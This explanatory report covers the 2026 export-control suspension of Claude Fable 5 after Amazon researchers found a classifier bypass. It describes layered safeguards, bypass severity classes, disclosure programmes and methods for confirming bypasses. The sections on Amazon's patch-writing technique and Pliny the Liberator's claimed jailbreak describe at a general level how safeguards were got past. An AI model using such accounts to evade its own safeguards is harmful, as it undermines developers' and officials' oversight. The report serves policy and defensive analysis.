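# When to restrict access to an AI model after a safeguard bypass is found

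## Safeguards, bypasses and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping with harmful tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or designing a dangerous virus. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, screen traffic with separate software, look for patterns of misuse and limit who may use the most capable versions. A bypass, commonly called a jailbreak, is a way to get past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that many AI security experts think every current model can be bypassed in some way and that nobody knows a technical cure. Developers therefore expect bypasses to be found, and each time they must decide whether to leave the model as it is, repair the safeguard while people continue to use the model, or restrict access. Restrictions can range from blocking one kind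 of request to withdrawing the model from everyone.

Restricting a model usually hurts defenders as well as attackers, because the abilities in question tend to be dual use. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software helps both the thief who hopes to exploit them and the engineer who has to repair them, and both lose that help if the model is withdrawn. Whether restriction is worthwhile depends largely on how much the attacker loses, which is very little if the same help is available from another model, ordinary hacking tools or a skilled accomplice.

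The US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after the model's release, in response to a report of a single bypass. The developer, Anthropic, then switched the model off worldwide for more than two weeks. This was the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The dispute that followed was largely about how much the bypass had exposed.

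### The safeguards on Fable 5

Anthropic, a San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with its safeguards in place. It released Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for supplying its strongest models to cyber defenders and critical infrastructure providers. In April, it had released an earlier "Mythos class" model only to that group.

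Anthropic's main reason for the split was cybersecurity. Mythos-class models are very good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an intruder could use) and at writing exploits (code that uses those flaws). In its launch post, the company warned of "uplift" to malicious actors, meaning help towards serious harm that they could not have got from other sources, such as a search engine. It also acknowledged that much advanced use is dual use, so no simple list of forbidden topics would separate intruders from security engineers.

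Several layers of safeguards restrict Fable 5 users' access to those abilities. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, screen each exchange as it happens. The company also analyses past traffic for signs of misuse, and began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models, including business customers', for 30 days to make this possible. It controls who may use the version without cyber safeguards. No layer is perfect, but under this approach, which Anthropic calls defence in depth, it hopes that getting through all of them will be so slow and costly that the company will notice an attack before it reaches any scale.

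The classifiers are the safeguard that matters most for what followed. A classifier checks both the user's request and the model's reply, and stops Fable 5 from answering if either appears to involve a subject it covers. At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a rival model. Anthropic designed the cyber classifiers to catch exploit writing as well as other parts of an attack, such as reconnaissance and movement between machines inside a network. When a classifier blocked a request, the system passed it to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, and notified the user. According to Anthropic's early figures, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

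Any classifier lets some harmful requests through and blocks some harmless ones. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, and with Fable 5 Anthropic chose to block more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), posted on 30 June, gives the fullest explanation. Requests that touch on security range from plainly harmless to plainly dangerous, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. Between them are ambiguous requests, which clearly concern security but may well serve defence; Anthropic's example is looking for vulnerabilities in a program. A classifier has to block the dangerous requests, but Anthropic's classifiers also block the ambiguous ones and some that are probably benign.

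That band is the safety margin, which exists because nobody can place the boundary exactly. If the classifier slightly misjudges a request, or a user finds a phrasing that gets a little past it, what gets through is likely to be a harmless request of the kind the classifier blocks only as a precaution. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much wider than in any earlier launch, knowing that users would find the false alarms frustrating. They did, and security professionals recalled in an open letter about the case that people in their trade had joked about the protections on launch day.

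### How far a bypass reaches

Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of bypass by how far they take the user past the classifier and how many behaviours they unblock. In a minor bypass, the user gets past the classifier but stays within the safety margin or, at most, strays into the ambiguous region. A narrow harmful bypass unblocks a specific behaviour that the developer meant to prevent. Anthropic rates these as typically low to moderate in severity, reasoning that an attacker who can do only one forbidden thing is still far from a complete attack. A universal bypass unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviours with the same technique, and is the kind that worries developers most.

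So the narrowness of a bypass does not indicate how harmful it is. A narrow bypass may yield routine security work, or it may yield one dangerous thing. This distinction was easy to miss in June 2026, when officials and the company used the word "jailbreak" for findings of very different reach.

Before launch, Anthropic and others had searched mainly for universal bypasses. Participants in an outside bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting faults, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and the model complied with none of them. Anthropic reported these results itself, in its launch post. The partner's test used single requests, whereas a patient attacker can keep up a long conversation. A chart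 in the post shows Fable 5 making no progress on offensive tasks, but nobody in those runs was trying to evade the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards a universal bypass in a brief initial examination. Anthropic reported this at launch and added that preventing universal bypasses completely was probably impossible.

Anthropic had thus in effect predicted a minor or narrow bypass within days of release. It had told the government several times about the planned launch, and the government had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

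### From launch to suspension

Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the week of its launch and found a way to obtain security work that the classifiers should have blocked. Amazon sells cloud computing to Anthropic and has invested at least $13 billion in it since 2023. Herrera and Nolan wrote that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass. It is uncertain why the researchers were testing the model. Nolan reported that Politico quoted an unnamed source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on it, but Amazon may have acted on its own.

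The report then reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because AI-driven attacks might threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, he also stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. Axios reported that at least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. President Trump approved the decision to cut off access, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity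 weaknesses*.

Amazon has not confirmed any of this. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that Amazon does not share the details, according to a reply obtained by Reuters and published in Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

An Anthropic source told Axios that US officials called the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", which they did not specify. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the formal directive came at 5:21 p.m. In the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether that person was abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's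 own staff. Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. They were offline by about 10 p.m., while Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but by the following Tuesday the talks had ended with the controls still in force. The government first relaxed the controls on 26 June, in a second letter from Lutnick to the company, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The less restricted model therefore returned first, to a few US organisations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to the general public. On 30 June the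 government lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier against the technique. Lutnick confirmed the change in a post on X, writing that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

### What the bypass produced

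Anthropic's two descriptions of the output differ. In its statement of 12 June, the company wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration of the technique in which the model identified a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It did not mention exploit code. In its post of 30 June, it wrote that the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify "a number of software vulnerabilities" and that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how the flaw could be exploited.

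The addition matters because code that demonstrates an exploit takes an attacker a step closer to a working attack. Defenders find flaws every day and often write such code to prove that a flaw is real, but anyone who relied on the first statement would have thought the finding milder than it was. Anthropic did not explain the omission. It may have learned more between the two statements, since it complained on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence, although by then it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the directive. In the later post, Anthropic added that all eight of the other models it had tested on the exploit could produce the same demonstration.

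Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the firm Luta Security and has held two government advisory roles on cybersecurity, also reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. According to Kahn (2026) in *‘Fix this code’*, she found that the model had written patches for code with known flaws, and that the researchers had then manually turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. An attacker could use the same process, because the model had to locate a flaw before it could repair it. Moussouris nevertheless denied that this was a bypass in any useful sense. She argued that defenders need this kind of help and that any attempt to block it would weaken the model for them. She also said the technique did not give access to the ability that sets Mythos apart, which is finding several vulnerabilities and chaining them into a whole attack without human help.

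The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gave a much more serious account. Citing public reporting, it described a method that unlocked the model's unrestricted cyber capabilities, including finding "zero-day" (previously unreported) vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. This is hard to reconcile with the other descriptions, in which the flaws were already known and there was one demonstration. None of these descriptions comes from the Amazon researchers. Anthropic and Moussouris had at least read the report, and their accounts are more specific, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in a mild reading and had chosen the reviewer.

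Anthropic's classification of the Amazon technique as minor is open to some argument, even on the company's own facts. Anthropic calls the work the technique unblocked routine defence. But it also gives finding vulnerabilities as its example of an ambiguous request, which is one step closer to harm than the safety margin, and exploit code seems closer still. The "minor" label is defensible if many weaker models will do the same thing, but it is harder to defend from the content of the output alone.

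### Two accounts of the dispute

On the night of the suspension, Anthropic disagreed that "a narrow potential jailbreak" should lead to the recall of a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, though it did not dispute that a bypass existed. The company wrote that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to bypasses of this sort, and that applying this standard evenly would therefore stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer. It said it supported a power to block unsafe deployments if the government used it through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, but it did not think this action met those conditions.

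The administration's account came chiefly from a post on X on 13 June by David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way through the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. According to him, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and "Dario refused" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). He said the government then issued the control "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as the company had made a repair. He also argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon in need of regulation, so he found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate such a weapon could be anything but serious. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable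 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks presented all this as what he believed to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government, so it is a second-hand account by a supporter of the decision.

Other officials supported him on the main point. They told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, and that Bessent had told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision. An official told Axios that the talks began early on Friday and went on for hours, but Anthropic's source placed the demand at 1 p.m. and described no earlier warning. Both accounts come from unnamed people. It seems clear that Amodei argued the bypass was narrow and that the company kept the model available until the directive arrived. Whether that amounts to refusing to fix a fault depends on what was possible in the time. The deadline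 on 12 June was an hour and a half, and the new classifier was developed over the following two weeks.

Anthropic assessed whether an attacker could have got the model's outputs elsewhere, while the administration was concerned with the capabilities behind the safeguards. An official told Axios that other models on the market were not national security threats because none surpassed the level set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government. By that reasoning, a bypass of Fable's safeguards is alarming even if it has produced only ordinary material, since the next person may get more. Anthropic's evidence does not really address this worry, because comparing outputs shows what one technique produced but not how soon somebody will find a broader one. However, the officials quoted in the press claimed that this particular bypass had already unlocked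 dangerous capabilities, and they gave no example.

The bypass may not have been the only cause of the suspension. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. The security agencies had lost some trust in Anthropic when it gave about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. Semafor also reported a suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, but could not establish what evidence supported it. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about the bypass. Anthropic was also in an open feud over its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, though Sacks denied that this played a part.

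A month later, Jeffrey Kessler gave a different emphasis again when explaining the directive. Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. He told a House committee that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had made that evaluation itself, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the department. CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the repaired safeguards on Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it fits poorly with the idea that weak safeguards justified the directive, though one could still judge that no safeguard is strong enough for a model of this class.

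### The legal basis of the directive

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence to export something. He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule under the Export Administration Regulations for cases where goods or technology might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order applied to users inside the United States because the regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

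Lawyers doubted nearly every step. The central difficulty, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a Fable user receives only answers to prompts, never the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work). The Bureau itself explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as release. The government might reply that access ultimately amounts to release because rivals can distil a model from its answers. According to the essay, though, people can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the regulations still exclude that version from the definition of a deemed export. Mayer Brown added that the Bureau had issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treat remote use of cloud software as not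 an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if it already had that power. The firm accepted that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual basis for fearing their use by foreign intelligence services, but it considered the extension from those services to every foreign person in the world unprecedented.

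An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later.

### What the case left unsettled

Nobody had written down beforehand what should trigger a restriction. Anthropic's position implies that a bypass should do so only if its consequences are serious, while the official who spoke to Axios implied that any bypass is enough if the model is capable enough. The two rules lead to opposite decisions on Fable 5. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick asking for the criteria and evidentiary thresholds he had applied (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that developers had no common standard for which findings to treat as urgent, and that governments had none for when to act. It had begun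 to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

A rule based on consequences needs a way to show whether a capability is specific to one model. The House members asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer or also existed in other public models, including open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and which no developer can recall. By then, about 100 security professionals had signed the open letter to the government, in which they argued that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" at it. They named several other models that they said could do the kind of code review Amazon had described. The signatories know the field, but their claim is weaker evidence than a test would be. Anthropic's own comparison is also limited as evidence because the company had the most to lose.

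The case also raised the question of who should judge a bypass. Amazon, which reported the fault, was a large investor in Anthropic. Anthropic assessed the fault in its own product and picked the outside reviewer, whom an unnamed source close to the administration's thinking then dismissed as a "radical Democrat". The Commerce Department acted without the review by other departments that an ordinary licence application receives, and Kessler told Congress that it needed none. Shortly before the directive, Amodei had proposed that government should have the power to block a model that third-party assessment shows to be unacceptably risky, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) suggests that Amazon's report was such an assessment. The report did come from a third party, but the House members still had to ask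 Lutnick which evaluators had taken part in the decision and who in the administration could reverse it.

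## Confirming a reported bypass and finding what it unblocks

Choosing a response to a bypass requires first confirming that it works on the product people use and finding out what it lets them do. In June 2026, much of that work came after the decision. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon while the models were offline.

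### How reports reach developers

Most people who find a bypass can't take it straight to the developer or raise it with the White House, as Amazon and its chief executive could. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete way to report a bypass. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), they write, either exclude bypasses from their disclosure programmes or have no such programme. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit for AI safety research, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Both have reported bypasses and would gain from better terms. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal bypass, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions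 for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Developers that accept reports mostly do so through bug bounties with strict terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal bypass that draws out detailed information about biological threats. Accepted applicants get a set of harmful biology questions and free access to a copy of the newest model with its live classifiers. Anthropic grades their submissions against an internal rubric, at its sole discretion. Participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement that bars them from revealing any bypass without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

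Some secrecy is necessary, because attackers could use a technique before the developer repairs the safeguard. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that the secrecy agreements have no end date and do not clearly allow a researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Instead of signing, some researchers publish the technique on social media, where attackers can also read it.

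They also object to developers rating the severity of flaws in their own models. A company that advertises how well its model withstood testing has a reason to rate a finding low, and a bypass that one company puts in its top class may get a very low rating at another. Fear of lawsuits may also make a company reluctant to acknowledge a report. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. That motive is plausible, but they give no case in which a developer is known to have ignored a report because of it.

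Google has given a different reason for not paying for bypasses. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company said a reward programme is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues" because its main purpose is to encourage direct reports of security vulnerabilities and abuse. Google has also said that fixing such issues takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can block a whole class of techniques when given a few examples. The Fable case partly supports them, since Anthropic trained a classifier against Amazon's technique in about two weeks. Google's argument is mainly about whether to pay for reports, and it still asks people to report harmful answers through the product itself. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the in-product forms, they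 found no way to describe a method rather than a single bad answer, and they received no acknowledgement of their complaint.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a more permissive channel for reporting cyber bypasses. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing on the timing with the company, and tell other affected developers. Anthropic pays nothing for these reports, and the channel covers only Fable 5. The company also said it was setting up a team to monitor its key reporting channels around the clock. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the cyber and biology terms to outside pressure, since the risk in biology is hardly smaller.

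They ask all leading developers to make four changes:

- Limit confidentiality to harmful outputs and full prompts, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a repair or a set period, and can notify governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the grading rubric in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it, ideally with a right of appeal.
- Keep reporting routes open all year, for cyber and for weapons of mass destruction alike.
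- Share data on bypasses and repairs with other developers as a matter of routine.

In the medium term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them against one standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo that allows reasonable time for a fix. It would then help the finder publish, and pay a bounty from a fund supplied by the developers. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into that centre's process, although it depends on developers choosing to take part.

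A clearinghouse would hold many working bypasses, which would make it a target, and the essay hardly discusses this risk. In the Fable 5 case, Amazon reportedly told Anthropic promptly, so the lack of a reporting channel was not the main problem. A clearinghouse might still have helped by giving the company and the government the same graded assessment at the same time, if it could produce one within three days of a launch.

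### Reproducing the result

Whoever receives the report needs complete transcripts, with the exact prompts and replies in order, the model version, the date and any tools the model could use. The recipient cannot tell from a verbal account whether the model produced a dangerous passage or the researcher put it together afterwards. That question arose with Amazon's report, in which the researchers had turned some of the model's output into test scripts by hand. Developers already require this kind of detail for ordinary software faults. Anthropic, for example, does not pay for a security report that lacks the detail needed to reproduce the fault.

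Testers should then repeat the attempt on the live product with every safeguard on. A harmful answer from a laboratory copy without classifiers shows what the model can do, but not whether a customer could get that answer. With Fable 5, testers must also record which model answered, because blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8. A reply from Opus 4.8 may mean that the classifier worked, and a tester who overlooks this could wrongly record that the safeguard failed.

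Testers also need to count every attempt, because a model's replies vary from run to run. Five screenshots of successes could come from six attempts or from five thousand. A low success rate makes a bypass less useful to an attacker, since each failure takes time and risks attracting the developer's attention. MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, recommends running tests both with and without the bypass technique. Otherwise testers may credit the technique with an answer the model would have given anyway.

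Failing to reproduce a reported bypass does not show that it never works. Suppose testers try it 20 times without success. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes that chance 5%, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 0.14. The bypass could therefore work up to 14% of the time, which is enough for an attacker who can automate retries. A bypass with a true rate of 5% would fail all 20 times in more than a third of such tests.

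More failed attempts lower the upper limit on the success rate, but slowly. With no successes, the limit is approximately three divided by the number of attempts, so testers need about 300 straight failures to bring it down to 1%. The calculation also assumes they are using the technique correctly. If they have misunderstood it, or if the developer has changed the classifier since the report, even 300 failures are weak evidence about what the finder achieved. It is sensible for the developer to watch the finder repeat the attempt before anyone rejects the claim.

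### Checking the output, the breadth and earlier use

A model can write a confident description of a flaw that does not exist, or exploit code that does not run. Someone with the relevant expertise has to check whether the output is correct and whether an attacker could use it. For exploit code, this usually means running it against a test system cut off from any network.

Large tests produce too many outputs for experts to read, so researchers often use other models as judges. Franco (2026) ran hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using 7,826 different harmful requests. Because tests with a single judge report too many successes, a panel of three judge models re-examined every apparent success, and Franco counted only those that a majority confirmed. A panel cannot correct a mistake that all its members share, and even a unanimous verdict doesn't prove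 that a piece of code works. MLCommons warns that a judge's overall accuracy can hide poor performance on particular kinds of technique, and recommends checking each kind separately.

The expert's independence matters too. Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her for her review of Amazon's report, according to an account quoted by Willison (2026). This removes one reason to doubt her findings, though the company still chose her. She also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. A reader could accept her account of the output without sharing that opinion about policy.

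Once the original result is confirmed, testers can try the same technique on other tasks to find out how broad the bypass is. They might start with similar tasks and move on to requests that the safeguards should certainly block. In Anthropic's biology bounty, this test is part of the submission because everyone works from the same set of questions. Here too, one failed attempt on each of 20 tasks is very weak evidence about whether the technique works on any one of them. Breadth later counts towards the severity score, so a hasty test can make a bypass look less severe than it is.

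Meanwhile, the developer can search its usage logs for anyone who used the technique before the report. Anthropic gave this as one reason for keeping Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. The logs should therefore have covered the whole period from the model's release to its suspension, and Anthropic could have searched them to check the suspicion that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. But investigators find only the patterns they know to look for, so they might miss an attacker who varied the wording enough.

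### A disputed report: Pliny the Liberator

Before Amazon reported its bypass of Fable 5, Pliny the Liberator, an anonymous figure who has published bypasses of many well-known models, had also claimed one. About a day after the launch, Pliny announced on X that Fable was "liberated". The evidence was screenshots of answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what Pliny presented as the model's system prompt (the hidden instructions that shape its behaviour). Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026) reports, citing *Time*, that Pliny began to publish techniques after several companies ignored private warnings.

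SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Anthropic denied this was a bypass of its safety systems. The company said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general, publicly available information. In its view, Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals, but the classifiers, which run separately, remained active. A wider review of recent usage had found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to obtain genuinely dangerous content.

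This reply addresses the right points: which model answered, how useful the output was and whether the logs contained anything worse. But outsiders could not check it. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, nobody had independently verified either side's account, and no full technical record was public. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, still stated without qualification that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". The headline could refer to either Pliny's claim, which Anthropic denied, or Amazon's finding, which Anthropic accepted as real.

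Some of Pliny's evidence would not have shown a serious failure even if it was authentic. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to keep them secret. It also did not list psychological manipulation among the subjects its classifiers covered at launch, so an answer on that subject could not show that a classifier had failed.

Anthropic's reply also used a demanding definition, telling SecurityWeek that a true bypass must defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. By that definition, a technique that gets past a classifier but yields only harmless material is not a bypass. On 30 June, however, the company called such a technique a minor bypass. The later usage is more helpful because it lets a developer admit that a safeguard failed and still argue that little harm resulted.

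### Four categories of cyber request

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cyber classifiers should and should not block. It sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging power or water systems by digital means | Block all |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits; moving from machine to machine inside a network | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
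| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding vulnerabilities that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Fixing vulnerabilities that someone has already identified; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow; any block is probably an error |

Prohibited requests help attackers far more than defenders, or could cause very great harm. High-risk requests are part of the daily work of penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester's request may read exactly like a criminal's, and a classifier usually cannot tell from the text who is asking and with whose permission.

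When an official is deciding whether to restrict a model, the kind of request the bypass unblocks matters more than the fact that a safeguard failed. A bypass that unblocks only low-risk requests gives attackers little, but one that reliably produced working ransomware would be serious even if it did nothing else.

Most of what Amazon obtained fits the two lower categories. Patching known flaws is benign, and finding flaws that weaker models also find is low-risk dual use. The code that demonstrated an exploit is harder to classify. Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk, with no exception for exploits that other models can write, and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. Read literally, that makes the demonstration high-risk. Anthropic may not count code that only proves a flaw is real as an exploit, but it does not say how it distinguishes the two.

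One high-risk item, which Anthropic calls "high-uplift vulnerability finding", covers only vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. Finding a flaw that rival models can also find is therefore low-risk. Anthropic reasons that when many models can find a flaw, defenders gain from having Fable find and fix it, but that a bypass which reliably exposed flaws no other model could identify would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Google (2023) applied the same idea before Fable, excluding from its reward programme any harmful use of an AI product that was "already possible with other tools". Its example was finding a flaw in open-source software that public analysis tools could also find.

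For this item, even perfectly reproducing the bypass does not settle the category, because the transcripts show only what Fable did, not what other models can do. The category can also change when another developer releases a stronger model. Anthropic does not define "easily" or "widely available", so testers could reasonably disagree about how to classify a flaw that a rival model finds once in 50 attempts, or only with expert guidance.

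## What an attacker could already do without the bypass

The capability gain from a bypass is the difference between what an attacker can do with it and what the same attacker could do anyway, using other models, software or people (the baseline). Testers can establish what the bypass allows by repeating the technique. The baseline depends on what assessors choose to count, and that choice can decide the result before any test starts. Almost no bypass matters if they count every hacking tool and every criminal for hire, but nearly all do if they count only a search engine.

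Assessors should write down what the baseline includes before they run a comparison. Otherwise a developer can wait for the results and include whichever rival did best, and an official who wants a restriction can leave that rival out. The baseline also needs a date. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, according to CAISI (2026), four days after the suspension of Fable 5. GLM-5.2 would have been missing from a baseline set on the day of the directive but required in one set a week later.

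The baseline also has to be specific to the task. SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that GLM-5.2 was roughly in the same range as Mythos at targeted searches for vulnerabilities. CAISI, using several benchmarks, judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities significantly weaker than those of the strongest closed US models. Both can be right, because finding vulnerabilities is only one part of an attack. Including GLM-5.2 in the baseline removes most of what an attacker gains from a bypass that unblocks only that part, but much less of the gain from one that unblocks a whole attack.

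### What belongs in the baseline

The least controversial thing to count is the help an attacker can get from other public models in normal use. That help should be subtracted from what the attacker gains through the bypass, and Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 rested on this kind of comparison. However, a company that hosts a model can watch how people use it. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used the leading closed models risked exposing their techniques and targets, and that this seems to have held some of them back. So two equally capable models may carry different risks if only one of them leaves a record of its use.

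Counting open-weight models usually lowers the attacker's gain from a bypass further, and the reduction is permanent because nobody can withdraw those models. An attacker can run one on private hardware, where its developer can't monitor the use. If an open-weight model does a task as well as a bypassed Fable 5, a careful attacker has reason to prefer the open-weight model, because Anthropic keeps Fable's traffic for 30 days.

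Safeguards on open-weight models rarely reduce what an attacker could already do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that safeguards had barely hindered its tests of recent open-weight models. People also publish copies with the refusal training removed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, the model repository Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 collections of files advertised as uncensored or free of safeguards. In tests by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism, removing the refusal training from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, lowered its safety score from 97 out of 100 to about 3. The score measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether the answer would work. A small, old model adds little to the baseline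 for a hard task even if it never refuses, so only the most capable open-weight models matter much to that baseline.

A bypass gives an attacker no advantage in finding flaws that an ordinary security scanner would find anyway. It still helps a novice more, because a novice may not know what to do with a scanner's list of possible faults, and a model can explain the list and act on it. The baseline should therefore state how skilled the attacker is.

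The gain from a bypass is smallest when the baseline includes experts the attacker could hire. A good enough team can do nearly anything a current model can, so the model's only advantages are in price, speed, scale and secrecy, though these can still be large. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for one of its simulated attacks, a 32-step intrusion into a corporate network. A long attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85 and one by GLM-5.2 an estimated $46, although GLM-5.2 tended to stall at around step 11. The gain is much larger for someone who cannot recruit an expert without being reported to the police than for a government with its own hackers, which would mostly save money.

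People disagree most about whether the baseline should also include other models whose safeguards an attacker could easily bypass. If it does, one capable rival with poor safeguards can bring the attacker's gain close to zero. Whether it is legitimate to include these models depends partly on what the baseline is for.

### Added risk and absolute danger

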